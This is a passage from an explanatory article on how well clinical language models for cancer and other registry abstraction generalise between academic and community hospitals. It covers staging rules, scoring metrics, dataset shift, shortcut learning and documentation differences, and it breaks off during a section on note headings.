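# How well clinical language models generalise across academic and community hospitals and documentation styles

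## What clinical abstraction is and how its accuracy is measured

Clinical abstraction is the work of reading a patient's medical record and entering a defined set of facts from it into a structured form. Most of the detail in a record is in prose, such as doctors' notes, radiology reports and pathology reports. Other doctors can use this prose, but the facts in it are hard to count across patients. A health department that wants to know how many colon cancers its region had last year, and how far they had spread, needs codes and dates. People have long done this work, but hospitals and researchers now use large language models for part of it. These are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text that can read a long document and answer questions about it.

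Published accuracy figures are limited evidence that a model which abstracts records well in one hospital will do so in another, because they come mostly from large university hospitals or from collections of records that researchers selected and cleaned. Much everyday care takes place elsewhere, and doctors there document it in their own ways.

Much abstraction supplies data to registries. The US National Cancer Institute defines a cancer registry as an information system for collecting, storing and managing data on people with cancer, and similar registries cover stroke, heart disease and surgery. American hospitals and clinics have more than 1.9 million new cancer cases to register each year and, according to *Automated Extraction of Cancer Registry Data from Pathology Reports*, still depend heavily on trained people to register them by hand. Fuchs, Satusky and colleagues (2026), in *Large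 language models for cancer registry abstraction*, describe registrars who each process hundreds of cases a year and spend several hours on each. Researchers can wait up to three years for a state registry's finished data.

### One patient's stage, abstracted by a person

Take an invented patient whose surgeon has removed a cancer of the sigmoid colon, the stretch of large bowel just above the rectum. A pathologist examines the specimen and writes a report. In a narrative report, one written as free prose, the key finding might read:

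> The tumour penetrates the full thickness of the bowel wall and invades an adherent loop of small intestine.
>
> Two of eighteen pericolic lymph nodes contain metastatic carcinoma.

A synoptic report sets out the same finding as a fixed list of labelled items with set answers:

> Tumour extent: invades adjacent organ (small intestine)
>
> Regional lymph nodes: 18 examined, 2 positive

The College of American Pathologists has promoted the synoptic form since 1998, according to *Synoptic reporting by summarizing cancer pathology reports using large language models* (Rajaganapathy, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025). Many reports combine this form with loosely organised prose. At the Mayo Clinic, the large academic hospital group whose records the study used, pathologists describe the specimen and diagnosis in prose and also fill in a synoptic part.

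A cancer registrar, the trained abstractor who keeps a hospital's cancer registry, now has to turn this into codes. One field is Summary Stage, a single digit for how far the cancer had spread. *Summary Stage 2018* (Ruhl, Callaghan and Schussler, 2025), the National Cancer Institute's coding manual, assigns 0 to a cancer that has not broken out of the cell layer where it began, 1 to one confined to its organ, 2 to direct growth beyond the organ, 3 to spread to regional lymph nodes, 4 to both direct growth and regional node spread, and 7 to distant spread. An 8 covers benign and borderline tumours, chiefly of the brain, and a 9 means unknown. In an organ with a wall, such as the colon, growth through the wall into a neighbouring organ counts as direct growth. The patient also has cancer in nearby nodes, so the registrar's provisional answer is 4.

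The 4 is provisional because Summary Stage draws on the whole record. A CT scan showing deposits in the liver would change it to a 7. A radiology report that only called some lymph nodes "enlarged" would not change it, because registrars must ignore that word for solid tumours, along with "palpable" and "lymphadenopathy", unless the patient's treatment implies that the nodes were involved. If a scan suggests cancerous nodes but the pathologist finds no cancer in them, registrars use the pathologist's finding, provided the patient had no treatment before surgery.

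The registrar also codes the tumour in the TNM system, in which T grades the primary tumour, N the lymph nodes and M distant spread. The American College of Surgeons' *STORE 2027* (2026), a coding manual for cancers diagnosed from January 2027, has separate fields for the clinical and pathological versions of each letter, and further fields for patients treated before surgery. Under the Kentucky Cancer Registry's rule for pathological T, *pT Classification*, registrars copy the category that the treating physician documented. If there is none, they work it out from the best information available, and when in doubt they choose the lower category. The correct entry for the invented patient therefore depends partly on rules that are not in the patient's record, and a model needs those rules too.

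### The same entry made by a language model

Fuchs and colleagues tested five models on this kind of task at UNC Health, a system of 16 hospitals in North Carolina, with Summary Stage as one of eight fields. The 5,939 patients had nearly 1.7 million clinical reports, a median of 202 each. The researchers first had to reduce the amount of text, because models tend to get worse at finding a fact as the text around it grows. Two oncologists picked the five types of document most likely to matter (pathology, radiology and operative reports, progress notes, and the "history and physical" that a doctor writes at first assessment). The researchers then kept only documents from 60 days before diagnosis to 365 days after it, which brought the median down to 39. This filter relied on a diagnosis date that a human registrar had already entered, which a live system would not have.

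The model receives the documents along with a prompt, which is a written instruction. For each field, the UNC team supplied the official description, the permitted codes and the coding instructions from national manuals, and asked for the patient's value. They gave no worked examples and did no training on UNC's records. A general-purpose model that works from instructions alone, as these did, is called a prompted model. A trained model has parameters that its developers fitted to labelled records, often from one hospital. Few hospitals have the staff to label records for every registry field.

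The answer must also be in the format the registry requires, such as the digit 4 rather than a sentence about spread. The UNC models had to return each answer as a structured record containing the field, the code and an explanation. The researchers corrected a few predictable errors, such as a missing point in a code for the tumour's site, and counted every other invalid response as wrong. In *Digital Registrar*, Chow, Chang and colleagues (2026), working at a hospital in Taiwan, constrained their model more tightly. Their software uses a mask built from the list of permitted answers to block any other output at each step. This prevents malformed codes, but the model can still choose the wrong code from the list.

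The last step is checking, which people and software usually share. *Development and Validation of a Generative Artificial Intelligence-Based Pipeline* (Carlisle, Pace and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at the University of California, San Francisco, that reads prostate MRI reports. It checks each reply against the expected format, retries a failed request up to five times, and lets researchers compare the extracted values with the source report on screen. The team's headline result, a 100% completion rate on 1,800 reports, means that the pipeline returned output for every report. The team did not measure accuracy again, relying instead on two of its earlier studies.

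### Scoring the answers

To score a model, researchers need a reference standard, the set of answers they take as correct. Fuchs and colleagues used existing hospital registry entries, which certified specialists had made as part of their routine work. Chow and colleagues had two Taiwanese pathologists label all 893 reports from their hospital afresh, and a third, senior pathologist settled disagreements. Existing registry entries cover thousands of patients with little extra work, but they include the registrars' mistakes, so a model can be marked wrong for a correct answer. Fresh labelling is slower, and in Chow's study the pathologists started from labels that a model had proposed, which might have swayed them. To check, the team had them label 196 of the reports without suggestions, and agreement was almost the same.

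Inter-rater agreement is how often two people who abstract the same record independently give the same answer. It sets a rough ceiling for any model: if trained readers differ on a tenth of the cases in some field, a score of 98% there is hard to interpret. Raw agreement also flatters the readers when one answer is much commoner than the rest, so many researchers prefer Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

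where p_o is the proportion of cases on which the two agree and p_e the proportion on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two registrars each mark the lymph nodes as positive in 20 of 100 patients, and give the same answer for 90 of the 100. Chance alone would produce agreement of 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. Kappa is then 0.22 / 0.32, or about 0.69, a good deal less impressive than 90%.

The simplest score for a model is exact match, the share of its entries that are identical to the reference. For the patient with colon cancer, entering 3 instead of the 4 counts as just as wrong as entering 0. Some fields don't need that much precision for the way the data will be used, so researchers accept near matches. The UNC team scored dates three ways (the same day, within seven days, and within 30 days), and the Taiwanese team accepted lymph node counts that were off by one.

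Exact match also hides the direction of a model's errors. Say a model reads the records of 200 patients for one yes-or-no fact, whether the cancer had reached the regional lymph nodes:

| | Reference: yes | Reference: no |
|---|---|---|
| **Model: yes** | 40 | 8 |
| **Model: no** | 10 | 142 |

Precision is the share of the model's yes answers that are correct, here 40 out of 48, or 0.83. Recall is the share of the true yes answers that the model found, 40 out of 50, or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here is 0.82. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two numbers, so a model cannot get a good F1 by answering yes to everything, even though its recall would be perfect. Exact match on the same table is higher, at 182 out of 200, or 91%, but most of the correct answers are no, and a model that always answered no would get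 75%.

For a field with several codes, such as stage, researchers calculate these figures for each code and then combine them. A macro average gives each code equal weight, while a micro average pools all the entries, so common stages dominate the result. Two studies can therefore report an F1 for the same field but calculate it differently. BERT F1, the main score that Rajaganapathy and colleagues used, is a different measure again, in which a second language model rates how close in meaning an answer is to the reference text. In their study, those ratings were higher than the share of answers that human checkers judged correct.

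Accuracy scores also depend on how missing information is handled. If a pathologist does not mention distant spread, the right entry could be "none" or a blank. Distant metastasis was the lowest-scoring field in Chow and colleagues' home-hospital test, which they attributed to inconsistent handling of absent evidence between the reports and the reference standard. They also counted a missing answer as wrong wherever the reference held a value, and the same model would have scored higher if they had skipped the blanks. The UNC team scored each field only on patients whose records all five models could process, which excluded some of the longest records.

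### Academic and community hospitals

An academic hospital trains doctors and does research, and is usually large and tied to a university. A community hospital is a general hospital that mainly provides local care. The everyday distinction is clear enough, but the terms have no common definition. The American Hospital Association counts nearly every non-federal, short-stay hospital open to the public as a community hospital, including most university hospitals. The Commission on Cancer, which accredits cancer programmes in the United States, separates academic from community programmes by the training they give doctors and the number of new cancer patients they see. In England, a "community hospital" is typically a small site for rehabilitation and minor care, and the district general hospital is closer to the American sense of the term.

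Researchers add their own definitions to these. One team may go by university affiliation, another by size, and a third may call every site outside the main campus "community". Knowing the health system does not help much either, because one system often owns hospitals of both kinds. UNC Health's 16 hospitals, for example, share an electronic record, and Fuchs and colleagues report one set of results for the patients they drew from it, so readers cannot tell how the models did at the smaller sites.

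### Testing at home and testing elsewhere

In the most common design, developers build a model on some of a hospital's records and test it on others. This keeps memorised records from inflating the model's score. Chow and colleagues excluded an older model from the comparison at their own hospital for this reason, because it had been trained on the reports being tested. But held-out records still share pathologists, templates and coding habits with the rest.

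External validation means testing the finished model on patients from a place or period not used to build it. The Taiwanese team ran their system on the 893 reports from their own hospital, then on 242 from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public research collection of reports from many institutions. The Atlas reports follow varied templates, many are older, and software had converted them from scanned pages to text, leaving some errors. Rajaganapathy and colleagues also added a sample from outside the Mayo Clinic. The UNC researchers, whose records came from a single health system, write that the generalisability of their approach "remains untested". Prompted models also need external validation, even though they have no training records, because the people who write their instructions and lists of permitted answers usually work from their own hospital's reports.

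### A health system that is buying

Health systems have begun to buy automated abstraction. On 19 November 2026 Layer Health, a Boston company that sells language-model software for reading charts, announced that Banner Health had invested in it and would use its platform for more than a dozen registries in cancer, stroke, surgery and heart care. Banner has 33 hospitals in six states, including university teaching hospitals and local general hospitals. It says it wants to bring in-house the registry work it now pays outside firms to do, to lower costs and gain more control over the data. The announcement included no estimate of savings and no independent performance figures (EconoTimes, *Banner Health Plans To Bring Registry Work In-House With Layer Health*, 2026).

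Earlier the same month Fairview Health Services, a Minneapolis system, chose the same Layer Health product. Pennic (2026), in *Fairview Health Services Selects Layer Health to Automate Enterprise Clinical Registry Abstraction*, relayed claims that it had saved the vendor's other clients more than 70% of the time per chart at over 98% accuracy. The article does not name those clients, so it is unclear whether the figures came from academic hospitals, such as Layer Health's customer Johns Hopkins Medicine (Layer Health, 2025), or from smaller ones. Fairview planned to check the software against its own past records before extending it from stroke to its cancer and heart registries.

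## Why the same model can score differently in another hospital

Fairview had good reason to check the software against its own past records, because a model can score several points lower in a second hospital, sometimes without being any worse at the job. Lasko, Strobl and Stead recount in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (2024) that Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model linking symptoms to disease in 1961, and it then failed on data from elsewhere. They argue that people should expect this "failure to transport" from any clinical model, however carefully its developers trained it.

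Developers cause some of these failures. A model may have overfitted, meaning it learned chance patterns in its training records, or it may have trained on information that nobody would have at the moment of use. Better methods can prevent both problems. Differences between hospitals are harder to deal with. Four matter for abstraction: the mix of patients and reports, the wording of facts, which facts are missing or stored elsewhere, and the rules that define a correct answer.

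### Four differences between hospitals

Synoptic pathology forms are easier for a model to read than prose reports, so its average score depends on how many of each a hospital produces. Lasko and colleagues point out that a model can do better at a new site that has more easy cases, and that a dishonest developer could assemble a flattering test set this way. The mix of questions also affects the score. In *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (2026), a prospective study of registry abstraction at several sites, a model's accuracy was 89.6% when every answer counted equally and 84.0% when each of the 232 questions did. Average accuracy was 96.1% on questions that flag a drug or an event, but 62.0% on questions about when an event happened. The same model would therefore score lower on a registry with more questions about dates.

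Hospitals also word the same finding differently. Notes on the invented colon cancer patient could say "Two of eighteen nodes positive", "LN 2/18" or "pN1b", and some abbreviations are understood only in the hospital that uses them. *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes* describes a prompted model that looked for patients living in nursing homes and similar places. In the University of Maryland Medical System, it missed only two of these patients. One patient's note used an acronym for the facility and was unclear in other ways, and the other's gave an informal, shortened form of the facility's name. *Harnessing large language models for reliable automatic Charlson Comorbidity Index scoring* tested models on a score that adds up a patient's other serious illnesses. Most errors in extracting diagnoses from the text came from non-standard abbreviations, local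 terms or ambiguous phrasing.

Sometimes the fact isn't in the documents the model reads. Suppose a second hospital treats a patient with the same colon cancer, but only the surgeon's operative note mentions that the tumour had grown into the small intestine. A model that reads just the pathology report would have evidence for Summary Stage 3 but not for the correct stage, 4. Lasko and colleagues explain why such gaps follow local patterns. Clinicians tend to measure and record what they suspect, so the presence or absence of an entry is itself informative, which statisticians call informative missingness. What staff record, when and how all depend on the site. In the comorbidity study, one class of errors arose entirely because the diagnosis lists were incomplete or inaccurate.

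Finally, two hospitals can define the same field differently, so the same answer may be correct at one and wrong at the other. The Maryland model wrongly flagged 21 patients as living in long-term care. Six lived in retirement or independent-living communities, three had only a recommendation for future placement, and two had stayed in addiction or recovery homes. A hospital with a broader definition would count some of those answers as correct. Lasko and colleagues give a larger example, a sepsis model from the records company Epic, whose performance dropped in outside testing partly because the testers defined sepsis more carefully. American cancer registrars share national manuals, which limits the problem for fields such as stage, but not for fields that one hospital or research group has defined for itself.

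### Covariate, prevalence and concept shift

Statisticians have their own terms for these differences. Write x for the text that the model reads and y for the correct answer. Each hospital has a joint distribution P(x, y), which gives the frequency of every combination of text and answer, and it factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y).

Dataset shift means that this distribution differs between two places. The three standard types differ in which factor changes.

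| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Clinical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x), how common each kind of text is | P(y \| x), the right answer for a given text | More pathology reports are in prose, but any given report would get the same stage |
| Prevalence shift, also called label or prior probability shift | P(y), how common each answer is | P(x \| y), how reports read for a given answer | Fewer patients have cancer in their lymph nodes, but reports on those who do read the same |
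| Concept shift | P(y \| x), the right answer for a given text | P(x), how common each kind of text is | Registrars at two hospitals enter different codes for the same report |

Concept shift can also happen over time at a single hospital. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of patchy shadows on a chest X-ray that radiologists would once have labelled bacterial pneumonia but might label COVID-19 after 2020.

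Covariate shift between hospitals is easy to detect. *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings* describes classifiers that predicted, from 20 clinical variables, which of two American hospitals a patient came from. Their average AUC was 0.94. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The patients clearly differed between the hospitals, but that alone doesn't mean a model would perform worse when moved from one to the other. The variables were also structured data, not text.

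Definitions of these terms vary. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* counts any difference in the inputs as covariate shift, even if P(y | x) also changes, because an unmeasured factor can alter both. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that when the input fully determines the answer, the same change can be both covariate and prevalence shift. Abstraction often comes close to this case because the text usually determines the entry. For example, a hospital with fewer node-positive patients has a different mix of both texts and answers.

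A third variable makes it easier to classify differences in wording and missing facts. *Causality matters in medical imaging* adds z, the unobserved physical reality of the patient, and treats the image x as an imperfect measurement of it. A change in P(x | z), such as a different scanner, is an acquisition shift. A clinical note is also an imperfect measurement of a patient, and documentation style affects it as a scanner affects an image. If only the wording changes, a competent reader still reaches the same answer, so in terms of x and y the result is covariate shift. Missing facts are worse because they can cause concept shift. At one hospital, pathologists always mention invasion of a neighbouring organ, so a report that doesn't mention it means there was none. At another, surgeons record it and pathologists may not. Identical pathology reports can then have different correct answers,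 even though both hospitals follow the same rules.

The remedy depends on the type of shift. For prevalence shift, developers can keep the model and adjust its predicted probabilities with Bayes' rule, according to *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021). When annotators at two sites follow different policies, *Causality matters in medical imaging* offers no clear statistical solution, and people may have to relabel some of the data.

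### When the mix of reports changes

The numbers in this example are invented. A model abstracts synoptic reports with 97% accuracy and narrative reports with 85%. At Hospital A, 90% of the reports are synoptic, so its overall accuracy there is

0.9 × 97 + 0.1 × 85 = 95.8%.

At Hospital B only 40% are synoptic, and the same model scores

0.4 × 97 + 0.6 × 85 = 89.8%.

The score has fallen by 6 points although the model is exactly as good on each type of report. Now suppose that Hospital B's narrative reports are also harder to read, so that accuracy on them is 80%. The overall score becomes

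0.4 × 97 + 0.6 × 80 = 86.8%.

The total gap is 9 points. Six of them come from the different mix of report types, and the model would have lost these even if its accuracy on each type had stayed the same. The other 3 come from a 5-point drop in accuracy on narrative reports, which make up 60% of the total.

This kind of calculation comes from demography. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, trace it to a 1955 paper by the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa on how much of the difference between two populations' death rates comes from their make-up by age, sex and race. The split depends on which accuracies are used as the standard. The 6 points attributed to the change in mix are calculated with Hospital A's accuracies. Accuracy on narrative reports is 17 points lower than on synoptic ones at Hospital B, compared with 12 points lower at Hospital A, so the same change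 in mix lowers accuracy by more when Hospital B is the standard. Kitagawa's two-part method uses the average of the two hospitals.

| Standard used | Points from mix | Points from lower accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A's accuracies | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Hospital B's accuracies | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| Average of the two | 7.25 | 1.75 |

All three splits are correct, but the 6 and 3 fit the question a buyer is most likely to ask: how far would the score have fallen if the model had been as accurate on each type of report as it was at the first hospital? Kitagawa also had a three-part version, which here assigns 6 points to the mix, 0.5 to lower accuracy, and 2.5 to the interaction, because the reports that became harder also became more common. A study can avoid choosing between the splits by giving the accuracy for each report type at each hospital.

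Real reports don't fall into two neat types, and machine-learning researchers have a more general version. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, began with a model that predicted employment from census data and was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where they had trained it, but 61% accurate in Maryland. Their method compares the two places on a shared population S, made up mostly of inputs that are common in both. If R_A(x) and R_B(x) are the model's average errors on input x at each place, the rise in error is

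(E_S[R_A] − E_A[R_A]) + E_S[R_B − R_A] + (E_B[R_B] − E_S[R_B]),

where E_A, E_B and E_S are averages over the inputs at A, at B and in S. The outer terms measure the effect of different inputs, and the middle term is the change in error on the same inputs. To find S, they train a classifier to tell the two places' inputs apart and give most weight to the ones it cannot place confidently. With their formula for S, the invented hospitals split into about 7.8 points for mix and 1.2 for lower accuracy. The method has nothing to compare when a type of report exists at only one hospital. If Hospital A had no narrative reports at all, nobody could say whether the model reads them less well at Hospital B or would have read them just as badly at A.

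### When the condition becomes rarer

Prevalence shift can sharply lower one score and barely change another. For example, a hypothetical model determines whether cancer has spread to the lymph nodes. Its sensitivity (recall) is 95%, and its specificity, the share of true no answers it gets right, is 97%. Two hospitals have 2,000 records each, but 20% of patients at the first have node spread and only 5% at the second.

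| | 20% prevalence | 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| True yes | 400 | 100 |
| Correct yes answers (95% of true yes) | 380 | 95 |
| True no | 1,600 | 1,900 |
| False yes answers (3% of true no) | 48 | 57 |
| Precision | 380 / 428 = 89% | 95 / 152 = 62.5% |
| F1 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy | 96.6% | 96.9% |

At the second hospital, more than a third of the model's yes answers are wrong, so a registrar who checks them will reasonably think the model is poor, even though its accuracy has risen slightly. Measures that summarise the whole table can also change with prevalence. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) gives an example in which sensitivity stays at 80% and specificity at 90%, but the Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses all four cells, falls from 0.70 on development data to 0.56 on deployment data where one case in ten is positive.

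Study design can produce the same effect. Researchers often collect extra examples of a rare condition to have enough for testing, which raises precision above what a hospital would see. *Evaluating algorithmic approaches to rare disease case-finding* therefore recalculates precision using the disease's frequency in the general population.

The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when prevalence changes. Medical statistics texts usually assume this too, but it isn't always true. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses of diagnostic tests, in which prevalence had a statistically significant association with sensitivity or specificity in about one in three. Specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each point that prevalence rose. If the invented model followed the low end of that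 range, its specificity at the second hospital would be 98.5% and its precision about 77%. That is still a large fall from 89%, but about half as large as the fall in the table.

### Shortcuts

A model learns whatever correlates with the right answer in its training records, including local documentation habits. Suppose the oncologists at one hospital write up every patient with metastatic cancer on a template headed "Palliative treatment plan". A model trained there can learn to record distant spread whenever that heading appears. It will do well on held-out records from the same hospital but badly at a hospital without that template. Researchers call this kind of pattern a shortcut.

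The clearest demonstration comes from X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the Clinical Center images, so the hospital an image came from was a strong clue to the diagnosis. Ranking the pooled images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A separate network correctly identified 99.95% of the Clinical Center's images. The pneumonia model trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those hospitals and 0.815 on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

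Those figures alone don't prove that the model used the shortcut, since the Indiana images could have been harder to classify. Zech and colleagues therefore built training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When one hospital's pneumonia rate was about ten times the other's, the model did better than one trained on balanced data on new images from those hospitals, but not on images from Indiana.

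Text offers similar clues, though the evidence is weaker. Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* that a model predicting hospital discharge relied on words in the notes that already referred to discharge. When they masked those words and retrained the model, its predictions became more cautious and better calibrated, but it was not consistently better at telling patients apart.

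Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, studied models that predict death within 30 days from discharge notes. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, and had a language model label each feature. Some features responded to formatting or to the marks left by removing patients' names. Performance improved when Mu and Chen blocked those features during training, and worsened when they blocked the same number of features related to mortality. But all the notes came from one institution, where a true shortcut should help the model. Since blocking these features improved performance there, many of them may have been noise that the model had overfitted to. The experiment cannot show how much they would have reduced performance at other hospitals.

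Models in both studies had to predict something that had not yet happened, so any kind of hint could help. In abstraction the answer is usually written down, so a model gains less from a shortcut. Training still cannot separate the written fact from a habit that always accompanies it. Lasko and colleagues add that experts use such habits too, as when a radiologist wants to know who ordered a scan and why. They argue that removing every local pattern from a model would make it more stable but less accurate, perhaps much less.

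### What a prompted model avoids

A prompted model has had no chance to learn which of a hospital's templates goes with which answer, and one experiment fits this. In *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use*, Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) gave a prompted model Stanford patients' notes with and without their templated and copied text. Removing this text changed average F1 by +0.004 across 13 facts about liver transplant patients and by −0.009 across seven facts about deliveries. The boilerplate evidently did little to help or hurt the model's performance.

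Prompting doesn't remove shortcuts altogether. Many prompts include worked examples, and *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) surveys research in which models picked up simple, unreliable rules from examples in a prompt. If all the examples come from one hospital, the model can pick up that hospital's habits.

Instructions can't supply a fact that is missing from the documents. In *Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation*, a language model reviewing breast cancer records left the cancer stage blank for 12.2% of patients, compared with 3.1% for doctors. This may be because stage often has to be pieced together from several findings.

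A prompt can state rules, but only if somebody knows what they are. The long-term care researchers reviewed the errors in Maryland and revised their prompt before using it at Johns Hopkins. *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026), a study of clinicians who wrote their own extraction instructions, leaves open whether those instructions would work at other institutions.

### When the reference standard varies too

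People prepare reference standards with more care in some places than in others, and that alone can change a model's score. Suppose a model is right on 96% of records at two hospitals, again for a yes-or-no field. The reference standard is wrong on 2% of records at the first hospital and 8% at the second, and its mistakes are unrelated to the model's. The model agrees with the reference when both are right or both are wrong, so its scores are

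0.96 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.02 = 94.2%

and

0.96 × 0.92 + 0.04 × 0.08 = 88.6%.

The gap of more than 5 points comes entirely from the abstractors. The gap will be smaller if the same confusing sentences mislead both the model and the abstractors, because they will make some of the same mistakes.

An error rate of 8% is plausible. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, manual review found that about 7.5% of the routine radiation oncology data used for testing was wrong. Model and human scores differed in about a quarter of records in the comorbidity study, and in roughly a third of those the model had correctly identified illnesses that the human consensus had missed or misclassified. At Johns Hopkins, 35 of the long-term care model's apparent false positives turned out to be human errors.

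Some facts are also harder for people to agree on. In the registry study with 232 questions, two experienced abstractors agreed about 98% of the time before they settled their differences, so the model, at 89.6%, had room to improve. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) covers six kinds of pathology and radiology report from institutes in the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the Czech Republic. The better models averaged only about 0.77, but with good prompts they performed about as well as expert annotators.

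Researchers also cannot assume that human agreement measured at one hospital will hold at the next. Suppose two registrars give the same answer on 96 of every 100 records at both of the hospitals in the lymph node example. Their kappa is 0.88 at the hospital where 20% of patients have node spread, but 0.58 at the one where 5% do, because more of the agreement at the second hospital is due to chance.

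## How records differ between hospitals

Several research groups have measured how much records differ between hospitals. Most compared only the text, or the patients it describes. A group in Australia was one of the few that also ran a model on the records.

### Triage notes in Melbourne and Gippsland

Emergency department staff write a triage note for each new patient, a few hurried lines on why the person has come. In *Why Do Self-Harm Prediction Models Struggle to Generalise?*, Chen, Conway and colleagues (2026) compared these notes at two public hospitals in the state of Victoria. Royal Melbourne Hospital, a large city referral hospital, supplied 399,111 notes from 2012 to 2017. Latrobe Regional Health, the main referral hospital for the mostly rural Gippsland region, supplied 171,170. Latrobe's catchment covers about 300 times the area of Royal Melbourne's but has fewer people. Psychology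 experts had labelled every note as self-harm or not, and 1.4% of Royal Melbourne's notes and 1.7% of Latrobe's were labelled self-harm.

One of the researchers, Vlada Rozova, had earlier helped to build a model that finds self-harm in Royal Melbourne's notes. Its area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over the whole range of recall, was 0.85 there and 0.78 at Latrobe. Random guessing would score about the share of positive notes, here under 2%, so 0.78 is still a strong result. Prevalence doesn't explain the fall, because self-harm was slightly more common at Latrobe, which on its own would have raised the score a little.

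The model works on terms, meaning single words and short runs of words, and it has no understanding of sentences. Each term in a note gets a weight called TF-IDF, which in its basic form is

weight = (times the term occurs in the note) × log(number of notes / number of notes containing the term),

so a word that turns up in nearly every note counts for little. To compare the hospitals, Chen and colleagues averaged these weights over all the notes at each one. They then took the cosine similarity of the two averages, a and b:

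cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

This measure equals 1 when two hospitals use every term in the same proportions and 0 when they have no terms in common. The researchers also listed the terms that mattered most for spotting self-harm at each hospital. To be listed, a term had to pass a statistical test of association with self-harm and rank in the top 5% for usefulness in a prediction model.

| Terms | Cosine similarity | Important at Royal Melbourne | Important at Latrobe | Important at both |
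|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 0.82 | 472 | 365 | 213 |
| Pairs of words | 0.63 | 701 | 460 | 156 |
| Runs of three words | 0.47 | 637 | 426 | 136 |

Staff at Royal Melbourne and Latrobe hospitals used much the same words but combined them differently. Only about a fifth of Royal Melbourne's important three-word phrases were also important at Latrobe. Part of that gap comes from sample size, because rare phrases pass a significance test more easily in a larger set, and Royal Melbourne had roughly 5,600 self-harm notes to Latrobe's 2,900.

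Some of the phrases reflect what each hospital does. Latrobe's list included "biba with police" ("biba" means "brought in by ambulance") and "under section 351", the part of Victoria's mental health law that lets police apprehend a person. The single word "police" was a consistent marker at both hospitals, so the difference is one of degree and phrasing. Royal Melbourne's list had more about the patient's circumstances, such as "recent relationship breakdown" and "recent social stressors", possibly because its emergency department had a mental health team and Latrobe's did not.

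The self-harm notes from the two hospitals were more alike in subject matter than in wording. Chen and colleagues used a small language model to group the notes by meaning, which gave 74 topics in Melbourne and 30 at Latrobe. Most were about methods of self-harm, mainly overdoses of particular medicines. Every Latrobe topic had a near match in Melbourne, but the matching topics had few words in common. Ten Melbourne topics, several of them about psychiatric illness, had no match at Latrobe. This could again reflect Melbourne's larger sample, or case mix, transfers between hospitals or local triage habits. The number of unmatched Melbourne topics also depended on the cut-off for a match, which was a judgement.

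A term-based model can only use terms that appeared in its training data. If Melbourne staff had always written "overdose", the model could not have used "od" in a Latrobe note. Language models can treat the two terms as synonyms, so they might close part of the gap between hospitals, as Chen and colleagues suggest, but their study did not test any language models.

### Different text is not lost accuracy

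In the Australian comparison, the two hospitals worded their notes differently and the model scored lower at Latrobe, but this doesn't show that the wording caused the lower score. To test that, the researchers could have rewritten Latrobe's notes in Melbourne's phrases and run the model again. They could also have trained a second model on Latrobe's own notes. If that model had also reached only 0.78, the notes there would be harder to classify. Chen and colleagues add that the experts may have labelled the two sets slightly differently, which would lower the score even if the wording were the same.

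Cosine similarity is also a poor guide to whether a model will abstract a record correctly. With plain word counts, "Lymph nodes contain metastatic carcinoma" and "Lymph nodes contain no metastatic carcinoma" share five words and have a similarity of 5 / √(5 × 6), or 0.91, but they report opposite findings. "Two of eighteen nodes positive" and "LN 2/18" share no words and have a similarity of 0, but a registrar would enter the same count from either.

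Text also varies within a hospital, since a nursing note and a discharge summary are different kinds of document. If two hospitals wrote identical notes of each type but in different proportions, any comparison that pooled the types would show a difference between the hospitals. Finding a shift in clinical notes is therefore "necessary but insufficient", as *Interpreting Dataset Shift in Clinical Notes* (Vaez-Ghaemi, Jia and Agrawal, 2026) puts it.

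### Section headings in four record systems

Layout affects abstraction more directly than vocabulary does, because where a phrase appears in a note can change its meaning. "Heart failure" under "Past Medical History" usually means that the patient has had it, while under "Family History" it may mean that a brother had it. An existing program for finding patients with heart failure therefore counts the phrase only under six headings. Its developers took the headings from one record system at the Mayo Clinic, GE Centricity, which follows a published standard for naming sections.

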